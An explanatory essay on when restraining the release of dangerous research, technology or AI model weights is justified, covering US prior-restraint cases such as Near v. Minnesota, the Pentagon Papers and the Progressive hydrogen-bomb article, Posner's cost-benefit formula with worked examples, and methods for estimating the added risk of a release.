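# Cost-benefit justification of restraining the release of dangerous information or technology

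## What it means to restrain a release, and what has to be weighed

Some knowledge and technology benefits most of the people who use it but lets a few do great harm. A paper on how a virus spreads may help one laboratory design a vaccine and another build a weapon. Whoever controls the material before it becomes public (an author, a journal editor, a funder, a company, sometimes a government) can permit its release, delay it, redact part of it, limit access to chosen people, or refuse to release it. A cost-benefit justification for anything short of permission has to compare what people could lose if the release goes ahead with what they could lose if it is restrained. The problem has come up with an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus from 2011, and two AI models that the United States suspended in 2026.

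In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave part of this problem the name "information hazards", which he defined as risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause harm. The definition excludes lies and forgeries and leaves the awkward cases, in which the accuracy that makes the information dangerous also makes it useful. Bostrom also separated data hazards, such as the DNA sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, such as the idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb. Redacting a sequence from a paper achieves little if a capable team only needed to learn that the work could be done.

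### Four kinds of release

A mistaken release does much more harm if no one can reverse it, and some kinds of release are far harder to reverse than others. A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. A hosted AI model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Open weights are a model's learned parameters, which the developer publishes for anyone to download.

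| What goes out | Who can stop it beforehand | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Authors, funder or journal; a government in rare cases | No. A journal can retract a paper, but copies and readers' knowledge remain |
| Software vulnerability | The person who found it | Partly. Nobody can recall the disclosure, but the software's maker can repair the flaw, which protects users who install the repair |
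| Hosted AI model | The developer | Largely. The developer can monitor use, block users or switch the model off, though users keep whatever they have already obtained |
| Open weights | The developer, up to the moment of publication | No. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer |

A developer who hosts a model can later publish its weights, but can't take them back once they are public. Similarly, a reviewer who wrongly withholds a paper can usually release it the next month, but can't recall a paper released by mistake. This is a reason for caution with papers and open weights, though a weaker one than it first appears. Withholding also does irreversible harm, since patients who die while a treatment is delayed are not helped by its later arrival, and stopping one release achieves little if someone else is about to make the same thing public.

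### Prior restraint, in law and in the wider sense

In American law, "prior restraint" has a narrow meaning. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court used the term for administrative and judicial orders that forbid certain communications before they occur. The typical example is a court injunction forbidding a newspaper to print a story. A fine or prison sentence imposed after the story is printed is a punishment and falls under different rules.

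The wider sense drops the first feature and keeps the second. It covers a funder that makes its grants conditional on review before publication, a journal that cuts a methods section and a company that keeps its own model off the market, because each prevents or delays a release before any harm has happened. "Restraint" on its own is wider still and covers any refusal, delay, redaction or limit on access, whoever imposes it.

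Removing a paper's methods section may have the same effect on the public whether the journal agrees to it or the government compels it, but the legal difference is large. Kraemer and Gostin (2012), in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, examined this difference for the H5N1 papers, which the US health department had asked two journals to redact. In their view, the request broke no constitutional rule because it was not binding. Had the department compelled the journals, or threatened the researchers' funding, it could have violated the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press. Journals sometimes refuse such requests, as the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* did in 2005 when the same department asked it not to publish a mathematical model of botulism in the milk supply.

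Some restraints fall between a voluntary request and an injunction, and their legal limits are not always clear. Researchers who learn classified information under a security clearance must keep it secret, but a publisher who lawfully obtains the same information may print it. The law on funding conditions is less clear. When Stanford University challenged a clause that required its researchers to get approval from the National Institutes of Health before publishing preliminary findings on artificial hearts, a federal court ruled that funded university research should be free from prior restraint. Kraemer and Gostin took the ruling as a reason to doubt broader secrecy clauses in research grants, though no court had directly tested such clauses when they wrote.

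### Why American courts distrust restraint beforehand

The modern doctrine began with a case against a Minneapolis scandal sheet, *The Saturday Press*. A 1925 Minnesota law let a judge shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance. In the autumn of 1927, the paper published nine issues full of antisemitic abuse, which accused the chief of police of graft and of illicit relations with gangsters. The county attorney, who was also one of the paper's targets, sued. A state court permanently barred the publishers from producing any paper of that kind, under threat of a fine or up to a year in jail.

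The U.S. Supreme Court threw the order out in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), by five votes to four. Minnesota's judges had made a serious argument for the law, that libel prosecutions fail to suppress scandal because the victims seldom go to court. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes argued that an authority with power to prevent publication would be a worse public evil than the scandal. The statute required the publisher to prove the articles true and to satisfy a judge that his motives were good and his ends justifiable. Hughes thought that if a legislature could demand this of one publisher, it could make every publisher prove the same things to any official it chose, and a complete system of censorship would then be one step away. He held that the right remedy for abuse was punishment after publication. Justice Pierce Butler objected in dissent that the decision left every state powerless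 to stop a business of malicious publishing, even after a court had judged it a nuisance.

*Near* set a standard of general immunity from prior restraint, with narrow exceptions. In Hughes's best-known examples, a government at war might stop a paper from printing the sailing dates of troop transports or the number and location of troops. He also allowed for obscenity and incitement to violence. The transport example makes most sense in terms of remedies, although Hughes did not explain the exceptions that way. An official libeled by a newspaper can sue and recover something, but no court can compensate drowned soldiers.

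The government tried to use the military exception forty years later. In June 1971 *The New York Times*, and then *The Washington Post*, began publishing parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam that ran to some 7,000 pages. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked for the Defense Department according to Teaching American History's *New York Times Co. v. United States*, had copied and leaked it. In *United States v. New York Times Company* (1971), the Southern District of New York temporarily halted the newspaper's publication of the study, reasoning that if the government eventually won, the irreparable harm to it would far exceed any harm from a few days' delay. After a hearing, the same court ruled for the newspaper.

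The U.S. Supreme Court, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), also ruled for the newspapers, less than three weeks after the first instalment. In an unsigned opinion of only a few paragraphs, the Court held that any system of prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against its validity, and that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. The justices wrote separately about how heavy that burden is, and they disagreed. Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no injunctions against news. William Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause an event comparable to endangering a transport already at sea. Potter Stewart asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people", and could not say that it would.

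Byron White's opinion is perhaps the most instructive for a cost-benefit argument, because he voted for the newspapers even though he was confident that publication would do substantial damage to public interests. One reason was that Congress had passed no law authorising such an injunction. He also doubted that an order could still avert much of the damage, since publication had already begun and many unauthorised people had access to the documents. White added that the government might still prosecute the newspapers under criminal statutes.

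Several reasons for treating the two remedies so differently recur in these cases. A prior restraint stops the public from hearing the idea at all, which is why Kraemer and Gostin describe it as a unique threat to free speech. A judge can examine a publication's effects when punishing it afterwards, but has to guess at them when forbidding it in advance. Brennan complained that the government's whole case rested on what publication "could", "might" or "may" do. Officials are also poor judges of material that embarrasses them, and the Pentagon Papers embarrassed several administrations.

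All of this assumes that punishment afterwards is a workable alternative. It mostly is for libel, but mostly not for a release that might contribute to an epidemic, since the person responsible could never pay for the damage and may be hard to identify. The doctrine developed around newspapers and public officials, and its preference for later punishment applies to pathogens or model weights only to the extent that later punishment works for them.

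The justices also disagreed about how much harm a short delay does. Chief Justice Warren Burger, in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court (1971), protested that no judge at any level knew all the facts. He observed that the *Times* had kept the documents for three or four months while it prepared its stories, and could have let the government review them in that time. Brennan thought every temporary order in the case had violated the Constitution, including those that judges issued only to give themselves time to think. In other contexts, courts allow brief restraints under strict conditions. According to FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment*, a licensing scheme for films or similar material can survive only if the government bears the burden of proof in court, the restraint lasts for a specified brief period, and a court can review the decision promptly.

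Justice Harry Blackmun, another dissenter, wanted the Court to weigh the press's right to print against the government's narrower right to prevent it, "upon properly developed standards", which he said did not yet exist. Welfare economics, which ranks policies by how well off they leave people, offers one possible standard.

### The economic terms

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For example, if a hypothetical computer attack would cost hospitals $50 million and has a 2% chance of happening, its expected harm is $1 million.

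Brennan's test, by contrast, requires proof that publication would cause the harm, however large the harm. Suppose one document is certain to cause the loss of a ship with 500 people aboard, and another has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills a million. The expected deaths are 500 and 10,000. Read literally, his test would let a judge block the first document but not the second. Brennan was prepared to assume that a court might suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, even in peacetime, but he still wanted that proof. The test is hard to defend on expected harm alone. It is easier to defend as a rule for judges who have good reason to distrust the 1%, because the party that supplies the number also wants the secret kept.

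To compare deaths with money, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so its value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure is not the price of any particular person's life. It comes from choices about small risks to individuals, so multiplying it by the death toll of a catastrophe that could kill a large share of a population applies it well beyond those choices.

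Discounting converts future gains and losses into present values. A loss of $1 million in twenty years counts as about $554,000 today at a rate of 3% a year, and about $258,000 at 7%. The choice of rate can therefore decide whether restraint is justified when the benefits of a release come soon and the harm comes late. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether to discount future deaths in the same way as future money.

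Analysts rank policies by social welfare, a single measure of how well off everyone affected is, but they can calculate it in different ways. Suppose a release earns a group of firms $10 million and costs a group of poor patients $5 million. An analyst who adds up the dollars will favour the release. An analyst who thinks money matters more to people who have little might count each dollar the patients lose three times. The loss is then $15 million, which exceeds the $10 million gain, so this analyst will favour restraint.

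An external cost falls on people other than the decision-maker. A developer that expects $20 million in profit from a launch has a financial reason to go ahead even if strangers bear $50 million in expected harm, which would leave society $30 million worse off. This is the standard economic argument for giving someone other than the developer a say. The argument also applies to people who restrain releases. An official who blocks a research paper loses nothing if a vaccine arrives a year late as a result, and the county attorney who went to court against *The Saturday Press* stood to gain if it stopped publishing.

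## Writing the comparison as a formula

When Blackmun complained in 1971 that nobody had developed standards for weighing the press's rights against the government's, American courts had already adopted a rough one and let it lapse. It came from *United States v. Dennis* (1950), in which a federal appeals court reviewed the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Judge Learned Hand held that a court should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech that would avoid it. Discounting here means multiplying the gravity of the evil by its probability, so Hand was comparing the harm done by a restriction with the expected harm it would avoid. He had treated negligence in much the same way in 1947, when he held that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution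 that costs less than the expected harm of the accident it would prevent.

Hand was reinterpreting a test from 1919, when Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government may punish words that create a "clear and present danger" of an evil Congress has a right to prevent. Under Holmes's wording, a judge considers how likely and how near the danger is. Hand added how bad it would be. According to Justia's *Subsequent Punishment*, four justices of the Supreme Court adopted Hand's wording in 1951, when the Court upheld the convictions. Chief Justice Fred Vinson reasoned that a government need not wait until plotters are about to strike.

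Hand's test is no longer the law for political advocacy. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Judges still weigh harms against benefits elsewhere in free speech law, and a law review article, *Free Speech Consequentialism*, describes such balancing as pervasive and seemingly unavoidable.

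*Dennis* was also a case about punishment, not prior restraint. A reviewer can make the same comparison before a release, but will have less evidence and therefore make more mistakes. The formula needs a term for those mistakes.

### Posner's version and where it comes from

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, supplied that term in 1986. Hammer (1988), in *Free Speech and the "Acid Bath"*, sets out Posner's formula and criticises it at length. Under the formula, a court should uphold a restriction if

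V + E < P × L ÷ (1 + i)ⁿ

The left side is the cost of restraint and the right side is the expected harm it prevents, converted to a present value.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value lost because the restraint withholds something useful | $200 million |
| E | Error cost | $50 million |
| P | Probability of the harm | Varies |
| L | Size of the harm if it happens | $100 billion |
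| i | Yearly discount rate | 3% |
| n | Years until the harm | 5 |

V depends on how valuable the material is and how much of it the public loses. The public loses more from a ban on a whole field of research than from the redaction of one procedure. The loss also depends on how easily people are deterred. Hammer explains that Posner compares a restriction to a tax on a commodity, which some producers pay while others stop producing. People who capture little of the benefit of what they publish are likely to stop early, as seems true of many scientists. Hammer adds that judges may underestimate the long-run loss, because people who have already invested in an activity tend to continue for a while under a burden that deters newcomers.

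E covers the harmless releases that officials restrain by mistake and the abuses that come with any power to restrain. If V already counts the loss of the paper under review, E should count only losses elsewhere, such as other papers that the same rule catches or that nervous authors never submit. Otherwise the reviewer counts one loss twice. Hammer thought E might be the most important term in the formula. A restriction on worthless speech could still fail if officials would have trouble telling it from valuable speech or if the precedent would spread.

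Posner's inequality follows from comparing expected social welfare under the two choices. Write W for welfare if there were neither a release nor a disaster, and D for the present value of the harm, L ÷ (1 + i)ⁿ. Let p₁ be the probability of the harm if the release goes ahead, and p₀ the probability if the reviewer restrains it. Then:

- Expected welfare with release: W + V − p₁D
- Expected welfare with restraint: W − E − p₀D
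- Gain from restraint: (p₁ − p₀)D − V − E

Restraint is worthwhile when the last line is positive. This is Posner's formula, with P equal to p₁ − p₀, the added risk. Hammer defines P inconsistently, in one place as the probability that the speech will cause the harm, which is close to the added risk, and in another as the probability that the harm will happen, which is p₁. The added risk equals p₁ only if the harm can't happen without the release. Restraint doesn't reduce the risk that an attacker will get the same information from a different paper or work it out alone. The added risk can also be negative. If publishing a software flaw helps defenders more than attackers, restraint raises the expected harm and fails the test even if it has no other downside.

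In the table's example, a $100 billion harm five years away has a present value of about $86.3 billion when discounted at 3% a year. Restraint costs $250 million in lost value and errors. Dividing $250 million by $86.3 billion gives a break-even probability of about 0.29%, so the benefits of restraint exceed its costs only if the release would raise the probability of the harm by more than that.

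If the release would raise the probability of disaster from 0.5% to 0.6%, restraint would prevent only the added 0.1 percentage points of risk. This would avoid about $86 million of expected harm, far less than the $250 million restraint would cost. A reviewer who used the whole 0.6% would calculate a benefit of about $518 million and wrongly approve restraint. Even if the 0.6% estimate is accurate, the reviewer's calculation is wrong because 0.5 percentage points of that risk would remain without the release. This mistake is easy to make because experts who estimate the chance of an engineered epidemic naturally give the total, and evidence about the added risk is much harder to get.

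The derivation also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and that a 1% chance of losing $100 billion is exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. V also has to be a present value, because many benefits of research arrive decades later. A reviewer who discounts the harm but not the benefits biases the comparison towards release.

### Choosing among several restraints

A restraint that passes Posner's test may still be the wrong one. Hammer pointed out that a blanket ban and a narrow restriction can both satisfy the inequality, and that a judge who wanted to minimise the loss to society would then have to choose the narrow one. The formula doesn't require this choice. Choosing the restraint with the smaller loss is enough when both prevent the same harm, but the narrower one usually prevents less, so the reviewer has to compare net gains.

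Now suppose the release would raise the risk from 0.5% to 1%, the other values stay the same, and the reviewer can choose among three restraints. Their costs and effects are hypothetical.

| Restraint | Added risk removed (percentage points) | Expected harm prevented | V + E | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse publication | 0.5 | $431 million | $250 million | $181 million |
| Redact the key method | 0.4 | $345 million | $60 million | $285 million |
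| Delay for six months | 0.05 | $43 million | $50 million | −$7 million |

Refusal passes the test easily, but redaction does better by about $104 million, because going from redaction to refusal costs another $190 million and prevents another $86 million of harm. An official who compares refusal only with unrestricted release will miss this difference.

Posner later built this step-by-step reasoning into the mathematics. Posner (2002), in *The Speech Market and the Legacy of Schenck*, let x stand for the strictness of regulation and looked for the value of x at which net benefits are greatest. He also changed the symbols. B is now the benefit of the speech, A the cost of administering a ban, H the harm, p its probability, d the discount rate and O the offence the speech causes. The best strictness satisfies

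A′(x) − B′(x) = −[pH ÷ (1 + d)ⁿ + O]′(x)

The prime marks the change in a quantity when regulation becomes slightly stricter. The left side is the extra administrative cost plus the extra benefit lost. (B falls as strictness rises, so subtracting its change adds a positive amount.) The right side is the extra reduction in harm and offence. Regulators should keep tightening as long as the right side is larger and stop when the two are equal. Offence (O) matters little for a pathogen paper or model weights, and Posner argued for giving it little weight even with ordinary speech, since many ideas that people now accept were deeply offensive when first voiced.

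The equation assumes that strictness can vary smoothly. That may be roughly true of a monitoring rule or the length of a delay, but a journal either prints a method or doesn't. For a choice like that, a table of net gains serves the same purpose as the equation. Posner offered his formulas as "a heuristic" for framing the problem, not as an algorithm for judges to apply.

His one firm conclusion from this approach was that the government should be able to regulate speech that is unlikely to cause harm if the harm would be grave enough. A rule that requires harm to be both grave and likely doesn't allow this trade-off between gravity and likelihood. Kent Greenawalt, a law professor writing in the same volume, thought judges should restore some of the trade-off when interpreting *Brandenburg*. He suggested that a 20% likelihood might be enough for speech urging a bombing that would kill hundreds,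 whereas speech urging an ordinary assault might require more than 50%.

Posner compared the leaflets against the draft in Holmes's 1919 case to the publication of a truthful formula for poison gas. The analogy fits dangerous technology better than it fits the leaflets. Political advocacy does harm mainly by persuading people, and *On "Clear and Present Danger"* points out that a test that lets the government step in just as an idea gains acceptance stops the free competition of ideas that Holmes also praised. A correct recipe for poison gas is dangerous without persuading anyone, and more debate won't make it less dangerous, so one of the usual arguments for leaving speech alone has less force here.

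### Hammer's objections and Posner's possible replies

Hammer wrote that the formula, stated generally, is true by definition and little different from telling a judge to make the correct decision. It becomes controversial when somebody assigns numbers to its terms.

Market prices let a buyer compare wheat with shoes, but free speech has no such market. Economists also assume that people can rank any two combinations of goods, and that a small change in one good makes only a small change in how well off people are. Hammer doubted that preferences about rights work this way. He quoted the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, who argued that most people would not let their right to breathe fall below a certain point, however much they were allowed to pollute in return. Tribe also warned that analysts tend to ignore or understate whatever they can't easily measure. Without an outside scale,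 a judge may rely on personal preference and present the result as a calculation. Other scholars, including Jed Rubenfeld, reject weighing speech against harm at all, however good the numbers are.

Posner proposed audience size as a measurable stand-in for value, and concluded that towns should have more freedom than the national government to restrict speech, partly because a local ban affects fewer people. Hammer replied that a smaller audience also reduces the harm and its probability, which Posner had left out. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a research paper. A thousand more readers means more people who might develop a treatment, but also more who might misuse the method, so the size of the readership doesn't help the reviewer decide whether to restrict the paper unless the reviewer knows which effect grows faster.

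Hammer found another problem in the argument about towns. Each town could justify its ban by pointing out that people can still speak in the next one, but if every town did this, there would be nowhere left to speak. Journals could reason the same way about a controversial paper, each setting V close to zero because another journal might print it. Developers could do so when estimating harm, each releasing a model because a rival's model already creates most of the risk. A calculation that treats everyone else's decision as fixed can be correct for each participant and still lead to a bad result for the group.

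Posner's 2002 chapter cites Hammer's critique, and parts of the chapter can serve as replies to it. Posner conceded that courts generally can't measure the benefits of speech. He also saw a risk that juries would underestimate them, since a riot is visible and a contribution to truth or happiness is diffuse. He therefore proposed assuming that the benefits are large and requiring proof of great harm. He compared this to American strategy in the Cold War, which put the front line at the river Elbe in Germany rather than at the Potomac. Similarly, courts that protect even worthless speech seldom have to prove the worth of valuable speech. Price, who writes on New Zealand media law, accepts this conclusion in *Free speech by the numbers* (2009), a short guide to the argument, despite finding some reasoning in law and economics simplistic. Posner made an exception, however, for speech that creates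 "calamitous dangers", and many hard cases about pathogens and AI models are disputes over whether that exception applies.

A reviewer who can't measure V can also work out the value at which the decision would change. In the first example, restraint prevented $86 million of expected harm, and errors alone cost $50 million. Restraint is therefore justified only if the release is worth less than about $36 million. Judging whether a paper is worth more than $36 million is easier than putting a price on it. This method reduces how much the reviewer has to guess, but it doesn't answer Tribe's objection, because it still puts everything on one scale.

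Hammer distinguished two ways that time enters the formula. A distant harm may be less likely because people have time to prepare for it. Discounting reduces its weight further, even if the harm is certain. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the break-even probability for the $100 billion disaster is 0.29% if it is five years away, about 1.1% if it is fifty years away, and about 4.8% if it is a century away. The threshold rises because the reviewer gives less weight to the people who would be hurt later, not because the release is safer. Posner could reply that the formula leaves the rate open, and that at a rate of zero a harm counts in full whenever it happens. He could add that *Brandenburg*, read literally, treats time far more crudely, since a harm that is even slightly too distant to be "imminent" doesn't count at all as a reason to suppress advocacy.

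The objection about bias is harder to answer. Posner himself acknowledged that judges belong to the government whose interests are often at stake, and Hammer added that they often decide such cases in a frightened political climate, as in *Dennis*. Van Alstyne argued in *A Graphic Review of the Free Speech Clause* that judges have historically tended to honour the First Amendment most when it mattered least, and that a more complex legal test may only give them more reasons not to uphold it.

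A very large L makes this worse. The evil in *Dennis* was the overthrow of the government, and almost any restriction seems minor compared with that. If the disaster in the first example would cost $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 35,000. Nobody can reliably distinguish a probability that small from zero, so an official who wants to suppress something can justify it just by describing a large enough disaster.

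Posner would reply that E is meant to correct for this, and that the government must show with some confidence that a restriction's benefits exceed its costs. But the correction is weak if the same official estimates E, because someone who wrongly thinks a pamphlet is dangerous will probably also think he is seldom wrong. Hammer suggested treating the First Amendment as insurance against abuses of power, which people might reasonably want even at a price above the expected loss. Posner's formula leaves out that kind of risk aversion, and including it would protect more speech. When the danger is a pandemic, though, people may also want insurance against the disaster, and it isn't obvious which insurance is worth more.

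### When a strict rule does better than weighing

One response to biased weighing is to forbid officials from weighing costs and benefits case by case. In *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?* (2016), the law professor Cass Sunstein asked why American regulators normally have to show that benefits justify costs, while free speech law prevents officials from restricting political speech on that ground. He rejected the explanation that speech is too hard to measure, since officials could still weigh costs and benefits informally. He gave more credit to the danger of official bias, but thought that institutional safeguards could reduce it. In his view, the best defence of the strict test is that the speech it protected has not turned out to be harmful, so its costs have been low. If so, a rule against case-by-case weighing can itself pass a cost-benefit test.

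Suppose officials propose 100 restraints. Five are justified and would each bring a net gain of $300 million, and the other 95 would each bring a net loss of $100 million. If officials weigh each case and approve all five good restraints but also 20 of the bad ones, society gains $1.5 billion and loses $2 billion. A rule forbidding all 100 restraints would leave society $500 million better off, even though it would allow five harmful releases. If safeguards cut the wrongful restraints from 20 to ten, weighing each case would be better than the rule by $500 million. It would be better by $9.2 billion if officials still made 20 mistakes but one of the five good restraints brought a net gain of $10 billion.

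The case for the strict rule therefore depends on how often officials err and on the worst thing the rule allows. Sunstein's doubts are mostly about the worst case. He thought the defence of the rule was probably correct for the United States from 1960 until 2001. In the 2016 draft he allowed that it might still be correct, but raised a question about terrorism and terrorist recruitment. In the version published in 2019 he extended the question to pro-terrorist speech and certain kinds of "fake news". In a 2015 column he had suggested that the value of extreme speech might be far smaller than its cost if it creates "a genuine risk of large numbers of deaths", although he still thought it almost always a bad idea to punish speech in a free society. Blackman (2015) quotes the passage in *Sunstein & Posner Moving Censorship from "Off the Wall" to "On the Wall"*.

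Sunstein's best defence is also hard to apply to dangerous technology because it rests on a record of about forty years, which is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a class of releases had a 0.5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in 41 years would still be about 81%. A clean record is reassuring about speech whose harms would show up every few years. But for releases whose worst outcome is a pandemic, observers would probably have seen the same record even if the strict rule's expected harm had exceeded its expected benefit.

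## Estimating how much a release adds to the danger

The added risk in Posner's formula is a question of fact, and a reviewer can go some way towards answering it with evidence. It helps to break it into four smaller questions:

1. Who might use the material to do harm?
2. What can each of them already get without it?
3. How much would the release add?
4. What would they still lack, such as skill, materials or money?

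Suppose a reviewer has to decide about a paper that describes one step in making a dangerous pathogen. The table gives hypothetical estimates for the ten years after publication.

| Who | Chance of a serious attempt | Chance of success without the paper | Chance of success with it | Added risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 20% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.002 |
| Small trained group | 2% | 2% | 5% | 0.06 |
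| State programme | 5% | 60% | 61% | 0.05 |

The release adds about 0.11 percentage points of risk. This is below the break-even probability of 0.29% in the first worked example above, so restraint would not be justified at those costs. The chance of a successful attack from any of these sources is much higher, about 3%, but nearly all of it comes from the state programme, which barely needs the paper.

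The paper doubles an untrained person's chance of success, but that chance is so small that doubling it adds almost nothing to it. More than half of the added risk comes from the small trained group, even though it is the least likely to try.

A release seldom supplies everything an attacker needs, so the danger it adds depends partly on what the attacker would still lack. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of working out a method alone, a 5% chance of having the laboratory skill and a 20% chance of getting the materials. If these are independent, its chance of success is 0.5%. Publishing a paper on the method might raise the 50% to 90%, but the overall chance would rise only to 0.9%. Skill and materials may become easier to get while the paper stays public, so the reviewer should consider future barriers as well as present ones. An AI model is harder to assess than a paper because it can help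 with several of these steps at once.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 a federal judge had to make this kind of estimate about an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had spent six months working out how the weapon works by reading public sources, visiting weapons plants and interviewing government employees. He had no security clearance and had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He wrote "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of around 40,000. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons and didn't even protect the secret.

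The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as restricted until officials declassify it. People call this the "born secret" or "born classified" rule because it covers an idea from the moment somebody has it. Writing while the case was under way, Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that the government didn't have to show that it had ever classified the information or that anyone had leaked it. The rule sorts information by subject, so it can cover facts that every plausible attacker already knows. But the Act also required "reason to believe" that the data would be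 used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation, so a court could have asked how much the article added.

Judge Robert Warren (1979) issued a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* after considering what he called the "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could later be corrected, while a mistaken ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

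The disparity is real, but it concerns only the size of the two losses, and Warren's findings about what the article would add were far more modest. He thought it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country move faster by helping it avoid some approaches that fail. On those findings, the article would matter only to a few governments, mainly by saving them time.

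Suppose a country would get a hydrogen bomb in ten years without the article and in eight years with it, and would then have a 0.1% chance of using it each year. Over the next fifty years, the chance of use is about 4.1% with the article and 3.9% without it. The article adds 0.2 percentage points, which is the figure to multiply by the harm of a nuclear war. Warren had a good argument that time matters, since Germany might have done better in the Second World War if its V-1 and V-2 weapons had been ready sooner. But in the findings attached to his order, he said only that publication "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed. He never estimated how much time it would save them.

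A panel of experts might have given him a better answer, but he declined the suggestion because he thought a panel would only produce more conflicting opinions. The experts in the case did disagree. *The United States vs. The Progressive* quotes one affidavit claiming that the article contained nothing a reader couldn't work out from well-known physical principles, and another claiming that the public material did not compel anyone to derive all the essential principles in it. Both concern how hard it is to get from the public record to Morland's article, and cross-examination might have helped to settle that.

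### Can collecting public facts add risk?

The government's best reply was that the article could be dangerous even if much of it was already public, because Morland had to recognise which facts were relevant, ask the right questions and put the answers together. Warren accepted this, and cited an elementary mistake about chain reactions that French physicists made in the late 1930s and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. A foreign scientist can also learn from a correct summary which of several published guesses to believe.

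This is right in principle, and some evidence supported it. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded. But Morland managed it in six months with very little scientific training, and a government with a weapons programme has far more physicists than a magazine. The risk a compilation adds depends on how much time and how many mistakes it would save a particular reader, which may not be much for a well-staffed programme.

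In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because the secret was already public. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found a government report on hydrogen weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it and another report by mistake, and both had been available for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret.

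Warren refused. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had obtained the information, but held that a mistaken declassification does not put a document in the "public domain". He may have been right about the law, but the reports' legal status doesn't affect how much risk the article added. If a foreign weapons programme had copied the reports, the article would add very little to what it knew. Warren had a better argument for dismissing the newspaper and magazine pieces that the defendants cited, which he found too vague and speculative to substitute for Morland's account.

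Other people's disclosures soon made the injunction pointless. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to a senator. He hadn't seen Morland's article, and his design was not as good. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September 1979, and the government moved to drop its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ever ruled on the born-secret rule, but Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, describes Warren's opinion as a precedent for later decisions about classified information.

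Warren therefore misjudged the added risk, and in particular p₀, the risk that remains under restraint. His order bound one magazine, but he weighed it as if it would keep the information from everybody. In March he couldn't have predicted Hansen's letter, but by June he knew that an amateur had already worked out the design once and that the reports had been in a public library.

The lawsuit itself may also have raised the risk. In April, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's affidavits had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. Without the case, foreign governments would have had to decide for themselves whether to trust a magazine article by an amateur.

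### Attackers, defenders and substitutes

Warren had little reason to ask whether the article would help anyone defend against a hydrogen bomb, but for other releases the help to defenders can decide whether publication adds to the danger. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would stop them. AI researchers had borrowed many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours defence. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that this depends on several conditions that may not hold elsewhere.

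Two of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions are whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and apply it. The others concern defenders. Publication helps defenders most if it brings more people to work on the problem, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to distribute. Software often meets all of these conditions, since a company can write a repair and send it to millions of computers. There is no such repair for people's tendency to believe a convincing forgery. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that nobody should assume disclosure favours defence in AI just because it often does in software. Their argument was conceptual, so a reviewer can use it to decide what to look for but not to estimate how large the effects are.

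Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question about substitutes into a procedure for assessing open weights. An analyst names a specific threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence for how much risk open models add, assesses how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found that most were too incomplete to establish an added risk. But they thought open models had already added considerably to the risk of people making sexual images of real people without their consent.

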